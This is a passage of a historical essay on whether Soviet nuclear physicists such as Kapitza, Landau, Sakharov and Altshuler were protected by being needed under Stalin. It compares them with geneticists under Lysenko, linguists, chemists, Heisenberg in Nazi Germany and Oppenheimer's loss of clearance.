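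Workers in a free country can organise much more easily, but they can still be wrong about how much their employer needs them. In August 1981 some 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept a reduced schedule running. The strikers had managed to act together, but they misjudged r, the share of their work that others could do, at least for as long as the government needed.

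A ruler also has to believe a threat before he will concede to it. Suppose he would lose 10 by conceding and 40 if the specialists went on strike. He should concede if he is sure they will strike, but not if he thinks the chance is below one in four. If the punishment for striking is death and the specialists only want a better editor for their journal, he will rightly assume they are bluffing.

### Why a dictator may not want the best people

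So far the ruler has had no reason to object to competence. *Dictators and Their Viziers*, a 2011 paper by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, introduces one. Sonin was referring to this paper when he wrote of a toy model. Gehlbach calls it the first model of the choice between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

In the model, a dictator chooses a vizier, or chief aide, whom plotters may try to win over. An able vizier is better at judging whether a plot would succeed, so he knows when betraying the dictator would benefit him. A less able one can't tell, which makes him safer. The dictator can't solve this just by promising rewards, because he may break his promises later. Threatening punishment isn't enough either, because he can punish a traitor only if he survives the plot. Dictators, especially weak ones, may therefore choose mediocre aides.

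Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, gives another reason. In his model, subordinates choose how loyal to be, and their loyalty affects the dictator's chance of survival. Those who are good at their ordinary jobs, such as running economic policy, have better prospects under the next ruler and so less reason to protect the current one.

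Both results depend on the subordinate being able to help bring the dictator down. Beria could have done so with his police, but a theorist in a closed settlement could not, so Stalin had much less to fear from a competent physicist than from a competent minister. Zakharov's argument does apply to physicists in one respect. They had little to lose from a change of ruler, because any successor would also want nuclear weapons, but they had very little influence over whether Stalin was replaced.

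A dictator can safely employ excellent specialists as long as their expertise is no use in a plot against him. He may become less tolerant of them if they gain a public following or powerful friends, which could also give them leverage.

### Work that is hard to supervise

Threats work badly on theorists because a supervisor doesn't know when to carry them out. A guard can count the sacks that a prisoner carries, but he can't tell whether a theorist is thinking about his work, and nobody will know if the theorist keeps a good idea to himself. If the supervisor punishes every delay as sabotage, people will avoid difficult problems and hide their mistakes.

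Rulers can get around this by giving two teams the same calculation or asking one expert to check another. Beria could compare some of what his physicists told him with what his spies had learned about the American bomb. A bomb test is also a very good check on their work, though it comes at the end. None of these methods can make someone have an idea, so a ruler who needs new ideas also needs specialists to put in some effort willingly. He may therefore have to let them read foreign journals, choose their methods and tell each other that they are wrong.

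A ruler grants this kind of freedom for the sake of the work, so specialists don't need leverage to get it, but it extends only as far as the work requires. Professional autonomy means that specialists control the content of their work, who does it, and how its results are used. A ruler who wants a bomb has good reason to let physicists decide how to calculate a chain reaction and some reason to let them choose their colleagues, but he can get the bomb without letting them decide what he does with it.

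## What the physicists' position protected and what it did not

Whether being indispensable protected Soviet physicists depends on what was in danger: their theories, their lives and liberty, their posts, or their say over the work and its use. A state can spare a physicist's life but take away his institute, or put him in charge of a laboratory but ignore his views on the weapons he designs there. Most of the evidence comes from the careers of Pyotr Kapitza, Lev Landau, Abram Ioffe, Andrei Sakharov and Lev Altshuler, an experimenter who studied how metals behave under the pressure of an explosion.

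### The theories

The theories fared best. Physicists in the atomic project used relativity and quantum mechanics throughout, and universities kept teaching both. *A new answer to the Needham Question* (2011) contrasts this with the damage Lysenko did to biology.

The state could replace a physicist more easily than a theory. If Landau was in prison, another theorist could do at least some of his calculations, but nobody had a substitute for quantum mechanics.

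It is less clear that anyone was about to attack the theories themselves, since the 1949 draft resolution did not call for a ban. Boris Altshuler, Lev's son and also a physicist, is sure that the bomb saved the theories. He writes in *Soviet Atomic Project and FIAN* (2022) that security officers woke Fock a few nights before the conference and flew him from Leningrad to Moscow. In Altshuler's account, high officials at the Kremlin, possibly including Stalin, then made Fock explain at a blackboard why the bomb needed relativity and quantum mechanics. Altshuler gives no source for this, and he dates the cancellation to early May, about a month after the Secretariat's decision, so his story adds little to the testimony about Kurchatov.

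It was easier for physicists to use the theories safely than to stop others from attacking those theories in print. In a 2009 talk, *Andrei Sakharov as a Physicist in All Spheres of His Activity*, Boris Altshuler recounts his father's memory of Igor Tamm at the weapons laboratory in the early 1950s. Tamm was shouting about an article in which Dmitry Blokhintsev, who had once worked in his department, repeated the charges of idealism. "He knows it isn't true, and he writes it!" Tamm picked up a chair and slammed it on the floor. Although he was helping the state build a hydrogen bomb, he apparently could do nothing more about the article.

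### Lives and liberty

Before the atomic project began, talent was poor protection. The secret police shot Matvei Bronstein, one of the country's best young theorists, in February 1938, and in April they arrested his friend Landau, the leading theorist at Kapitza's institute in Moscow. *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov, also spelled Kojevnikov, 1991) describes Kapitza's efforts to free Landau. Kapitza wrote to Stalin at once and got no reply. A year later he wrote to Molotov, and the police released Landau soon afterwards.

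Kapitza's appeals for Landau had nothing to do with the atomic project, since scientists discovered fission only at the end of 1938, when Landau had been in prison for months. Kapitza had recently found that very cold liquid helium flows without friction, and he needed a theorist to explain it. Landau did so, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Kapitza avoided asking whether an arrest was just in any of his appeals. He wrote that the prisoner's work was important to the country, and warned against a mistake that nobody could undo.

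This argument worked about half the time. The police freed Fock within days of his arrest in 1937, and the physicist Ivan Obreimov in 1941, after three years in the camps. But Kapitza failed to help several other prisoners, three of whom Kozhevnikov names. Kapitza also chose his cases carefully, so that officials would not tire of his appeals. Prisoners who had no one like him to write for them presumably did worse.

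Being needed could also lead the government to restrict a scientist's freedom. Kapitza had worked in Cambridge for 13 years when he came home for a visit in 1934, and the government refused to let him go back. According to the Federation of American Scientists, officials explained that the Soviet economy had grown so fast that the country was short of scientists. Sakharov turned down offers to leave fundamental physics in 1946 and 1947, but in 1948 the government put him in Tamm's hydrogen bomb group without asking him. *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, a chapter of an online biography, adds that Beria personally offered Sakharov a transfer to the weapons laboratory, so Sakharov could not refuse.

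The physicists in the project were much safer than Landau and Bronstein had been. None of its leading physicists seems to have gone to prison between 1945 and Stalin's death. The terror had also eased since 1938, so the project was not the only reason. But Sakharov got away with things that were still very dangerous. In the autumn of 1948 a security general invited him to join the Party, and he refused, telling him that he condemned the mass arrests of innocent people and the brutal treatment of the peasants. Sakharov had just thought of the "layer cake", the design that became the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, and he was not punished.

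Lev Altshuler's case is the best documented. In November 1950 a commission from Moscow asked every leading scientist at the weapons laboratory whether he agreed with the policy of the Communist Party. Only Altshuler and Sakharov said they disagreed with its treatment of genetics. Boris Altshuler quotes the commission's conclusion that such men did not inspire political trust and should no longer lead scientific groups. The authorities ignored what Sakharov had said, but they ordered Altshuler off the site at once, and he would probably have been arrested.

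Altshuler was still useful, because he and three colleagues had proposed a bomb that was smaller than the copy of the American one and nearly twice as powerful, which was due for testing in 1951. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he appealed to Avraamy Zavenyagin, a police general and one of the project's chiefs. Zavenyagin called Altshuler's remarks hooliganism, but agreed to take no action for the time being and see how Altshuler behaved. By later accounts, Khariton, the laboratory's scientific head, also telephoned Beria, who asked only whether Khariton needed Altshuler very badly and dropped the matter when he said yes.

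Boris Altshuler credits his father's rescue to both the bomb and the solidarity of his father's colleagues, and he is probably right about both. Beria couldn't judge for himself how valuable an expert on shock waves was, so he had to ask another expert. That expert, Khariton, happened to be on the elder Altshuler's side, and his word was enough without any threat.

This protection needed renewing. In January 1952, 14 months after the commission's visit, Khariton wrote an assessment of Altshuler's work for Beria because somebody had again proposed removing Altshuler. The assessment is included in a list of declassified papers in *Extreme States of Lev Altshuler* (2011), edited by Boris Altshuler and Vladimir Fortov.

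People the project could replace more easily had less protection. The same list includes a September 1948 report on the arrest of the laboratory's head of construction for disclosing secrets. A physicist's safety also did not extend to those close to him. According to Sakharov's memoirs, Yakov Zeldovich, one of the laboratory's leading theorists, had an affair with a prisoner, Olga Shiryaeva, and the authorities sent her to Magadan, in the far north-east, where she gave birth to his daughter.

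### Beria's honours list

After the first bomb test, the government secretly honoured the project's leaders. PBS's *Russian Politicians, Officials and Administrators* repeats a story that Beria based the awards on how he would have punished each person if the bomb had failed. Those he would have had shot became Heroes of Socialist Labour, and those who would have received the longest prison terms got the less prestigious Order of Lenin.

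PBS gives no source for the story, and it is hard to take literally. Beria is unlikely to have planned a prison term for each of the 260 people who received the Order of Lenin, and if the test had failed, he would have needed many of them to find out why. The story is believable enough as an anecdote about how people saw Beria. Khariton told his grandson that Beria was the most terrible person he had ever met.

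Beria had reason to be afraid too. Altshuler writes that Beria insisted on testing the copy of the American bomb before the better Soviet design because he knew what Stalin would do to him if the test failed.

Kozhevnikov found that the project's managers gave similar tasks to two separate groups and compared the results, perhaps because Beria wanted to keep the scientists dependent on him. Each group could then probably have taken over some of the other's work. This is the nearest evidence that Beria kept substitutes ready for his scientists, but it doesn't show that he had a list of understudies for Kurchatov and Khariton, and Kozhevnikov doesn't mention one.

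There were also good scientific reasons for having more than one group. In 1948 the government set up Tamm's team to help Zeldovich's with a hydrogen bomb design known as the "pipe". Two months after Sakharov began studying the pipe, which turned out to be a dead end, he proposed the layer cake instead.

### Posts

In the autumn of 1945 few Soviet scientists looked more secure in their jobs than Kapitza. He directed his own institute and ran a government department that made oxygen for industry by a method he had invented. Its new plant near Moscow produced 40 tons of liquid oxygen a day, about a sixth of the Soviet total. The state had made him a Hero of Socialist Labour that spring, and he and Kurchatov were the only scientists on Beria's nine-man Special Committee.

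Kapitza complained to Stalin about Beria in October and again in November. In the second letter he compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton but can't read the score. He wanted the project to concentrate on one approach instead of several at once, and he wanted orders to require a scientist's signature. Otherwise, he wrote, he should be allowed to leave. Kozhevnikov suspects that Kapitza didn't want to resign and was trying to gain more power over the project.

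If so, he had overestimated how much Stalin needed him. Stalin released him from the Special Committee in December, and the project went on without him, using the approach he had criticised. In April 1946 Stalin sent him a friendly note saying that his letters contained much that was instructive and that the two men might meet to discuss them. That same month a state commission reported favourably on his latest oxygen machine. The government then ordered a second, wider review and added three engineers whom Kapitza knew to be his opponents. The second report was much more critical, and in August he lost both the oxygen department and his institute. Kozhevnikov finds no document showing that Beria was behind this, but thinks it likely.

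Stalin reportedly told Beria of Kapitza, "I will fire him for you but you do not touch him." The Federation of American Scientists quotes the remark, which is about as hard to verify as the one about shooting the physicists later, but it fits what happened to Kapitza. He had already left the bomb project, so his usefulness to it can't easily explain why Stalin spared him. His fame abroad may have mattered more, or Stalin may have liked having someone who would criticise Beria.

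The Federation says that Kapitza then spent seven years under de facto house arrest. Kozhevnikov describes milder conditions. Kapitza lived at his country house because his Moscow home was on the institute's grounds. He did small experiments there, published papers, and held a university chair. He lost the chair in January 1950, officially because he had too few teaching duties, but apparently because he had stayed away from the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday.

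In July 1953, soon after the arrest of his enemy Beria, Kapitza wrote to Malenkov asking for his old status back. Within about a month the Academy had recognised his home laboratory, and in 1955 he became director of his institute again. Beria's arrest had improved his position, even though he was no more useful to the state that summer than he had been in the spring.

At the end of 1950, Ioffe lost his post as head of the Leningrad Physico-Technical Institute, which he had founded and run for three decades. Kurchatov, Aleksandrov and several other leaders of the atomic project had started their careers there. He had just turned 70, which gave officials an ordinary excuse to replace him, but his critics had also been calling him a cosmopolitan for two years. His former students had built an atomic bomb by then, but this didn't save his job. He had trained many of the people the state needed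 most, but it no longer needed him to run the institute. He later got a laboratory for semiconductor research, which grew into a new institute.

Vitaly Ginzburg had improved Sakharov's layer cake by suggesting a better fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. But when Tamm and Sakharov moved to the weapons laboratory in 1950, the authorities judged Ginzburg politically unreliable and left him in Moscow. In *Bygone days*, a memoir whose details fit only him among the members of Tamm's group, he writes that he was "only too glad" about this. He had little secret work left and could spend his time on physics he enjoyed.

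### Free speech behind barbed wire

The weapons laboratory was in Sarov, a closed town about 500 kilometres from Moscow that the physicists called the Installation. Sakharov lived there for 18 years, with an enormous salary by the standards of the time and half of a comfortable cottage. Barbed wire surrounded the town, and prisoners had built its roads, plants and housing. Until 1953 he could see long grey lines of prisoners going past his windows every morning, followed by guard dogs. In July 1946, when the laboratory was three months old, security officials were already restricting the staff's work and personal trips outside.

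Inside the closed weapons site, the theorists talked about politics. *The Ethos of the Nuclear Scientist*, an article by Vizgin, quotes Viktor Adamsky, who worked alongside Zeldovich and Sakharov and described "a kind of political club". Adamsky assumed that the security services knew about it and considered it a harmless amusement that theorists couldn't do without. He also remembered that a senior ministry official had repeatedly had to defend the physicists to the Central Committee. The official argued that if they were forbidden to say what they thought, even when it was complete nonsense, they would forget how to think about science as well. Tamm listened to the BBC in English and Russian and told his colleagues the news over breakfast and lunch.

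If Adamsky remembered the official correctly, the government tolerated the club for the sake of the bombs, and the physicists didn't have to demand anything. He was writing decades later and doesn't say when the club began, which matters because talk of this kind became much less dangerous after 1953.

He says the discussions never spread beyond the theorists' own departments, which was probably why officials tolerated them. In November 1950 Altshuler nearly lost his job for an opinion that would have been unremarkable in those discussions, because he gave it to a commission that had to write a report.

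### What the bombs were for

Most of the physicists wanted the Soviet Union to have nuclear weapons. Lev Altshuler called it a "categorical imperative" to build them quickly and restore the balance with the United States, and Sakharov felt he was a soldier in a scientific war. Vizgin finds that they mostly justified their work by its consequences, arguing that if both sides had the bomb, neither would dare to use it. This justification depended on what the leaders did with the weapons, over which the physicists had little influence.

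In April 1954 Kurchatov, three other senior scientists and the minister in charge of the project wrote an article warning that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make the whole planet uninhabitable. They sent it to Khrushchev, Malenkov and Molotov, but it never appeared in print.

In November 1955 the Soviet Union tested a much more powerful hydrogen bomb, and the explosion killed a soldier and a small girl many kilometres away. At the banquet that evening, Sakharov proposed a toast to the hope that their bombs would explode only over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who had commanded the test, answered with a dirty joke about an old man who prays to God to harden him and guide him. His wife tells him to pray only for the hardening, because she can do the guiding. Sakharov understood the joke to mean that scientists should make the weapons and let the leaders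 decide where to aim them. He later wrote that he felt as if someone had lashed him with a whip.

For a few months in 1958, Sakharov's views were useful to the government. He had calculated that every megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill up to 10,000 people through low doses of radiation. Khrushchev had just announced a halt to Soviet tests and wanted the Americans to look irresponsible, so he personally approved an article by Sakharov on the subject for publication abroad. Then he ordered new tests. According to Sakharov's memoirs, Kurchatov flew to the Crimea to talk Khrushchev out of it and failed. The tests resumed on 30 September.

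In July 1961 Khrushchev told the nuclear scientists that the country would resume testing. Sakharov passed him a note saying that this would help the Americans and harm the disarmament talks. At the dinner afterwards Khrushchev lectured him for half an hour or more, in front of everyone. According to the online biography, he told Sakharov to "leave politics to us – we're the specialists", and said he would be a jellyfish if he listened to people like Sakharov.

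Sakharov went back to work, and that autumn his team tested the largest bomb in history. He could not stop the test, but he could decide the size of the explosion, and he halved the bomb's possible yield of 100 megatons to reduce the fallout.

The physicists had one success, the 1963 Moscow treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Vizgin credits Sakharov and Adamsky with helping to initiate and prepare it. They did so by giving advice, without threatening to stop designing bombs, at a time when Khrushchev also wanted an agreement.

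### Why the authorities punished Sakharov

In July 1968 *The New York Times* printed Sakharov's essay "Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom", and the same month the authorities removed him from secret work. Seven years earlier he had told Khrushchev to his face that Khrushchev was wrong, and he had kept his job. Either the state no longer needed him, or it objected to his going public.

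The timing suggests that Sakharov was punished for publishing his views. In 1967 he had sent the leadership a confidential letter with much the same ideas and proposals as his essay. Boris Altshuler reports that Sakharov got no answer, but nobody punished him either. Sakharov is unlikely to have become much less useful within a year. When Lev Altshuler asked him why he had sent the essay abroad, Sakharov said he had decided to address people who were ready to listen.

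Other physicists left the project without dissenting in public and kept their honours. *A farewell to particles* (2023) lists Tamm, Zeldovich and Lev Altshuler among those who left. Zeldovich moved on to cosmology. He respected Sakharov as a physicist but, according to *Love story under the H-bomb shadow* (2013), was too cautious to support him openly. Evidently, scientists did not get into trouble just because the laboratory no longer needed them.

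These departures do show why the state could dismiss Sakharov without endangering its weapons programme. By the late 1960s it had large arsenals and a younger generation of designers. In 1950 it might have tolerated more dissent from him, but nobody knows how much, because he published nothing against the government then.

Sakharov remained free for more than eleven years after his dismissal. *Introduction to Collection "Physics in a Mad World" (an Abridged Version)* (2015) records that he returned to FIAN in 1969. He campaigned for political prisoners and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975 while living in Moscow. The state no longer needed his work, so something else must have protected him. *Igor Rostislavovich Shafarevich* (2018) argues that membership of the Academy and worldwide fame saved Sakharov and Shafarevich, a dissident mathematician, from harsher punishment. Since Shafarevich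 was not famous for weapons work, their standing seems a better explanation than gratitude for the bomb.

People around Sakharov had no such protection. In 1971 the cosmologist Erast Gliner was about to defend his thesis at the Ioffe Institute in Leningrad, with Sakharov as one of the examiners. According to *Nearly Forgotten Cosmological Concept of E. B. Gliner* (2023), the management told Gliner he could not defend unless he dropped Sakharov, and hinted that he could lose his job. Gliner refused on principle, and the management locked his papers away. Boris Altshuler had to work as a janitor from 1982 to 1987 because he had helped Sakharov and other dissidents.

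Sakharov lost his protection after he protested against the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. On 22 January 1980 the police seized him, and the government stripped him of his awards and exiled him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. That November Kapitza wrote to the head of the KGB, asking him to let Sakharov continue his scientific work. It was the sort of letter he had written for Landau, but Sakharov stayed in Gorky for another six years.

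Mikhail Gorbachev ended Sakharov's exile in December 1986 and soon wanted his advice on disarmament. Lev Altshuler told Sakharov that he was now on the top floor of power. Sakharov said no, he was next to the top floor, on the other side of the window.

### Refusing to work

None of these men gained a say in how the state used his weapons by threatening to stop making them. Kapitza came closest to making such a threat when he offered to resign in 1945, and Stalin accepted his resignation.

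Kapitza had done better in the 1930s. After the government detained him in 1934, he considered giving up physics for physiology, and officials objected strongly. He refused to tell the press that he was staying voluntarily. In a letter to a senior official, he compared the government to someone who had stolen a neighbour's violin and was using it to hammer nails into a stone wall. Within months of detaining him, the government decided to build him an institute. It also bought copies of his Cambridge equipment and gave him unusual freedom over money and staff. He may have had leverage because only he could do the work they had kept him for. But they needed him to have a laboratory anyway, and they never let him go back to Cambridge, which was what he had wanted most.

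Landau did manage to stop working on the bomb. He had done the work unwillingly, and the physicist Roald Sagdeev reports that he complained and even talked of suicide. Landau's colleague Isaak Khalatnikov, who took over his calculations, remembered him saying after Stalin's death that he was no longer afraid and would not do this work any more. Landau could leave because refusing had become less dangerous, and probably also because the project had someone to replace him. But being replaceable would not have helped him if he had wanted to bargain.

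Fear of losing useful work protected the theories well and made the lives of the project's leading physicists much safer, but it did not give them the freedom to leave. They kept their posts only while someone powerful thought them necessary. In all of this, the state was only holding back from acting against the physicists and their theories. To have a say over how the bombs were used, they would have needed leverage, but a physicist who was free to refuse, as Landau was by 1953, was one the project could do without.

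## Other sciences and other countries as tests

The careers of the bomb physicists do not prove on their own that being needed protected them. In the Soviet Union and elsewhere, some scientists whom nobody needed did just as well in the same years, and some people whose skills the state badly wanted did much worse.

### The Kharkov purge

In the early 1930s the leading physics institute in the Soviet Union was in Kharkov, Ukraine. Ioffe had founded it in 1928, and Landau headed its theorists. Shifman (2015), in *Introduction to "Physics in a Mad World"*, describes how well the government looked after it. During the famine of 1932 and 1933, when people were dying in the streets of Kharkov, the staff received food supplies. Foreign members got part of their pay in hard currency, which they could spend in special shops. Much of the work was practical. One group studied secret radar problems,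 and Alexander Weissberg, an Austrian engineer, was building a low-temperature station to help the nitrogen industry.

In 1937 the secret police wrecked the institute. Shifman counts eleven victims on the staff and names five the police killed: Lev Shubnikov, Lev Rozenkevich, Vadim Gorsky, Valentin Fomin and Konrad Weisselberg. Shubnikov, who ran a low-temperature laboratory, was 36. He had recently been studying alloys that stay superconducting in strong magnetic fields, the kind of material hospital scanners now depend on.

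According to *The life and fate of a Soviet physicist* (Physics Today, 2010), Stalin had learned of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, by 1942 and then stopped being careless with physicists' lives. But the mass shootings had already stopped by the end of 1938, when no Soviet leader was thinking about a bomb.

Nobody in power knew how useful the Kharkov physicists would soon be. In 1940 three of them, Fritz Lange, Vladimir Shpinel and Viktor Maslov, sent the government a memorandum called "The Use of Uranium as an Explosive", which included a method for separating uranium-235. The government did not take it up. That year the police handed the Kharkov institute's former head of neutron physics, the German Communist Fritz Houtermans, to the Gestapo. By 1941 he was in Berlin, where he worked out that a reactor could produce a new explosive element, now called plutonium.

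But the government knew that it needed oil. The Iofe Center's *Pulkovo case (1936-1937)* describes how the police used an invented story of a German-run conspiracy against geologists, astronomers and mathematicians in at least half a dozen cities. The case involved more than 100 specialists in Leningrad alone, and many of the victims had been searching for mineral deposits, mainly oil. People who could vouch for specialists did not always survive either. Georgy Pyatakov, deputy head of the commissariat for heavy industry and one of the main builders of Soviet factories, was shot in January 1937.

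The police were looking for spies, and the Kharkov institute was full of foreigners and people who had worked abroad. They arrested its former director, Alexander Leipunsky, as a Polish spy in June 1938. After eight weeks of almost continuous interrogation, he signed a statement that he had overestimated the importance of links with Western science and "played lackey to the West". The police then released him, which Shifman calls almost unheard of. They never arrested Lange, a German Communist, and Shifman says he does not know why. If the police were sparing the most useful people, it is hard to see why they would have chosen Lange over Shubnikov.

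### Prisoners at the drawing board

Andrei Tupolev was the Soviet Union's best-known aircraft designer when the police arrested him in October 1937. Stalin expected a war and wanted bombers, so Tupolev was clearly useful. The police put him in charge of a design team in a prison bureau in Moscow, where he and other prisoners designed the Tu-2, one of the best Soviet bombers of the war. The government freed him in July 1941, a few weeks after the German invasion.

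Sergei Korolev, a rocket engineer, was treated more harshly. In January 1938 the police shot the director and the chief engineer of his institute, which was developing the rockets that the Red Army later fired from lorries as Katyushas. They arrested Korolev that June and sent him to a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far north-east, where he nearly died. His mother and two famous pilots appealed for him, and in 1940 he joined Tupolev's prison bureau. He was freed in 1944 and launched the first satellite in 1957.

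Being needed did not keep either man out of prison. It probably saved them from something worse, though in Korolev's case only after somebody had drawn attention to him. The bureaus matter for 1949 because Beria had run the secret police while they were at their busiest and knew that the method worked. He had a tested way to lock Landau up and keep him calculating, if he had wanted to.

### Why farming did not save the geneticists

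The Soviet Union needed better crops far more urgently than it needed a bomb. Several million people had starved after the government forced peasants into collective farms in the early 1930s. Yet Lysenko's victory at the August session of 1948 largely ended Soviet teaching and research in genetics.

Holloway suggests that the state of the farms explains much of this. The geneticists and plant breeders were offering hybrids, which breeders make by crossing two inbred lines. Hybrids are unusually vigorous, largely because their two copies of many genes differ. If a farm lets them breed among themselves and sows the seed, only half of the new plants will have differing copies of any given one of these genes, and much of the vigour disappears. The farm therefore needs fresh hybrid seed every year. Producing that seed, keeping it pure and delivering it on time was close to impossible in the chaotic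 Soviet countryside.

Lysenko's methods were simpler. A farm could carry out his most famous one, moistening and chilling seed before sowing, in its own barn. Hardly anybody checked whether his methods worked. They also had a political advantage, because they never required him to criticise the collective farms, as a scientist would have done by saying that good seed was useless without good distribution.

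The geneticists' work was hard to replace, but Stalin thought he had a replacement. In terms of the earlier model, he believed the share of their work that others could do was close to one. He could keep believing this because a bad harvest may be due to drought, pests, lazy farm managers or sabotage, which makes it a poor test of the science behind it. Testing a bomb gives a much clearer result. Kurchatov had no rival who could promise Stalin a bomb made without nuclear physics, and any such rival would soon have had to produce a working bomb.

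Holloway's account helps explain why Lysenko was believable, but not why Stalin acted when he did, since the geneticists had been gaining ground that spring. Stalin's support did not end the argument either. Pollock (2009), in *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again*, finds harsh criticism of Lysenko inside the Central Committee in Stalin's last years, and a botanical journal printed attacks on his theory of species in 1952. Khrushchev then supported Lysenko, and the Party fully rejected Lysenko's promises of great harvests only when Khrushchev fell in 1964.

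The atomic project did shelter one geneticist. Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky had stayed in Germany through the war, and a Soviet court sentenced him to ten years for it. He was close to death in a labour camp when the project's managers tracked him down, because they needed someone who understood how radiation affects living things. From 1947 he worked as a prisoner in a closed laboratory in the Urals, where he could keep using genetics after the August session had driven it out of the universities.

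### Fields without a bomb

Comparative linguists had nothing that Stalin's government urgently wanted. They group languages into families by regular correspondences, such as Latin *p* and English *f* in *pater* and *father*, and infer that the languages in a family descend from a common ancestor. Nikolai Marr, who died in 1934, taught instead that languages began in great variety and were merging, and that they passed through stages that matched the development of society. His followers had made this the official Soviet theory.

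Kojevnikov writes that after August 1948 Marr's followers copied Lysenko's session, even the titles of the speeches. The ministry changed the curriculum in 1949. Viktor Vinogradov, the most senior opponent of Marr's followers, publicly repented and gave up his post as a dean at Moscow University. A few linguists lost their jobs, and many more had to renounce their views. By early 1950 the comparative school was close to defeat.

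Then, in April, the leaders of Soviet Georgia presented Stalin with a new Georgian dictionary and introduced him to its editor, Arnold Chikobava. Chikobava detested Marr's theory, partly because it ranked Georgian below the Indo-European languages. Stalin, himself a Georgian, asked him to write an article. *Pravda* printed it on 9 May, opening a debate that Stalin joined on 20 June with an article against Marr's school. The school's leaders lost their administrative posts, and Vinogradov took charge of a new, merged institute.

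The linguists were rescued without being indispensable, but they needed luck. Kojevnikov compares Stalin's system to what physicists call a chaotic system, in which small local events have large, unpredictable effects. Nobody could foresee which of the thousands of letters to Stalin would reach his desk, but once he took an interest in a matter, it became supremely important. A group with a patron like Beria presumably needed much less luck.

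The chemists survived their dispute without any such rescue. It concerned the theory of resonance, which describes some molecules as a blend of several structures. Chemists can draw benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, with alternating single and double bonds in two ways. In the real molecule all six bonds have the same length, so neither drawing is right, and the theory treats the molecule as a combination of both. In 1949 two young Moscow chemists, V. M. Tatevskii and M. I. Shakhparonov, called the theory Machist because it described a real molecule in terms of structures that existed only in the mind.

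The attackers targeted the principle of superposition, by which a quantum state can be a combination of simpler ones. Nuclear physicists used the same principle every day, but the needs of the atomic project evidently did not prevent attacks on quantum theory in chemistry. Some of the attackers did useful work themselves. G. V. Chelintsev, who opened the campaign and had a rival theory of his own, was a capable chemist at a military academy.

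Pechenkin reports that after a national conference in June 1951, supporters of resonance lost part-time jobs, and for a while the leading journals did not print their articles. He remarks that such things happen even without ideology. He credits this mild outcome partly to Aleksandr Nesmeyanov, a chemist who had just succeeded Vavilov as president of the Academy and who, like Vavilov, tried to get through the campaign without dismissals. Chemists could also drop the word "resonance" and go on making dyes, fuels and explosives as before, which probably helped.

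Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, is a more mixed case. In the early 1950s the Soviet state let writers denounce it as a "bourgeois pseudoscience" while engineers built computers for weapons calculations. Holloway credits mathematicians from the atomic project with helping to rehabilitate the subject in the mid-1950s. One was Sergei Sobolev, who had signed the 1952 letter to Beria and co-wrote a 1955 article defending cybernetics in *Voprosy filosofii*. But Stalin had died by then, and many other subjects were getting easier to discuss, so cybernetics might have recovered without the mathematicians' help.

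Biologists then used cybernetics as cover for genetics. Supporters of cybernetics hoped for much more, including a say in how the country was run, but they didn't get one. In the 1960s the government turned down their plans for a national computer network. In December 1969 Leonid Brezhnev, the Party leader, told a closed meeting of the Central Committee that specialists' systems were "only auxiliary means for resolving problems of administration" and that making decisions remained the business of the Party.

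### Heisenberg and Himmler

In Germany, a similar attack on physics began and ended before fission was discovered. The supporters of "German physics", led by the Nobel laureates Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, rejected relativity and much of quantum theory as Jewish. In July 1937 the SS newspaper called Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, a "white Jew", meaning a non-Jew who thought like a Jew. Heisenberg, who expected to move to a professorship in Munich, wrote to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. His mother gave the letter to Himmler's mother, whose family she knew.

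The SS investigated Heisenberg for a year. In July 1938 Himmler wrote to him that he disapproved of the attack on him and had stopped it. He advised Heisenberg, when speaking to his students, to separate scientific results from the person and politics of the scientist who found them. In practice, Heisenberg could teach relativity if he left out Einstein, much as the editors of *Uspekhi* did in 1952.

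Himmler protected Heisenberg because he thought Germany needed him, though not for a bomb, since fission would not be discovered for another five months. He told his deputy, Reinhard Heydrich, that Germany could not spare a man who was still fairly young and could train a new generation. He also thought Heisenberg might be useful to the SS's believers in the "world ice theory", a crank cosmology in which much of the universe is made of ice. A ruler's idea of what he needs may protect people even when it is very strange.

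Other things also helped Heisenberg, including contact between his mother and Himmler's. Ludwig Prandtl, an aerodynamics expert whose work was vital to the air force, had spoken to Himmler on Heisenberg's behalf, so a specialist the state plainly needed vouched for one whose value was less obvious. Heisenberg still did not get the Munich chair, which went in 1939 to Wilhelm Müller, an opponent of modern physics.

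### Oppenheimer

The United States could bar physicists from their work, though it did not shoot them. In 1943 army security officers refused to clear J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, because of his past links with Communists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, overruled them on 20 July. His order, quoted in Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind*, was to clear Oppenheimer regardless of what they knew about him, because he was "absolutely essential to the project".

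Groves kept other people on in the same way. Nuclear Secrecy, a blog on nuclear history, prints a letter he wrote after the war, as he handed the project over to David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. He warned Lilienthal that the FBI had derogatory information on some of the staff and recommended giving the problem "the most careful consideration".

In June 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one to deny Oppenheimer access to secrets. Campbell (1954), who voted with the majority, quoted the general manager, Kenneth Nichols, in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*. Nichols wrote that Oppenheimer had been "absolutely essential" in the war but was now "far from being indispensable", partly because other scientists had become more skilled. The Commission had used him on only six days in the previous two years.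 Campbell called this finding "compelling".

Oppenheimer may have been safe only while the bomb depended on him, but there are at least three other explanations for why he later lost his clearance.

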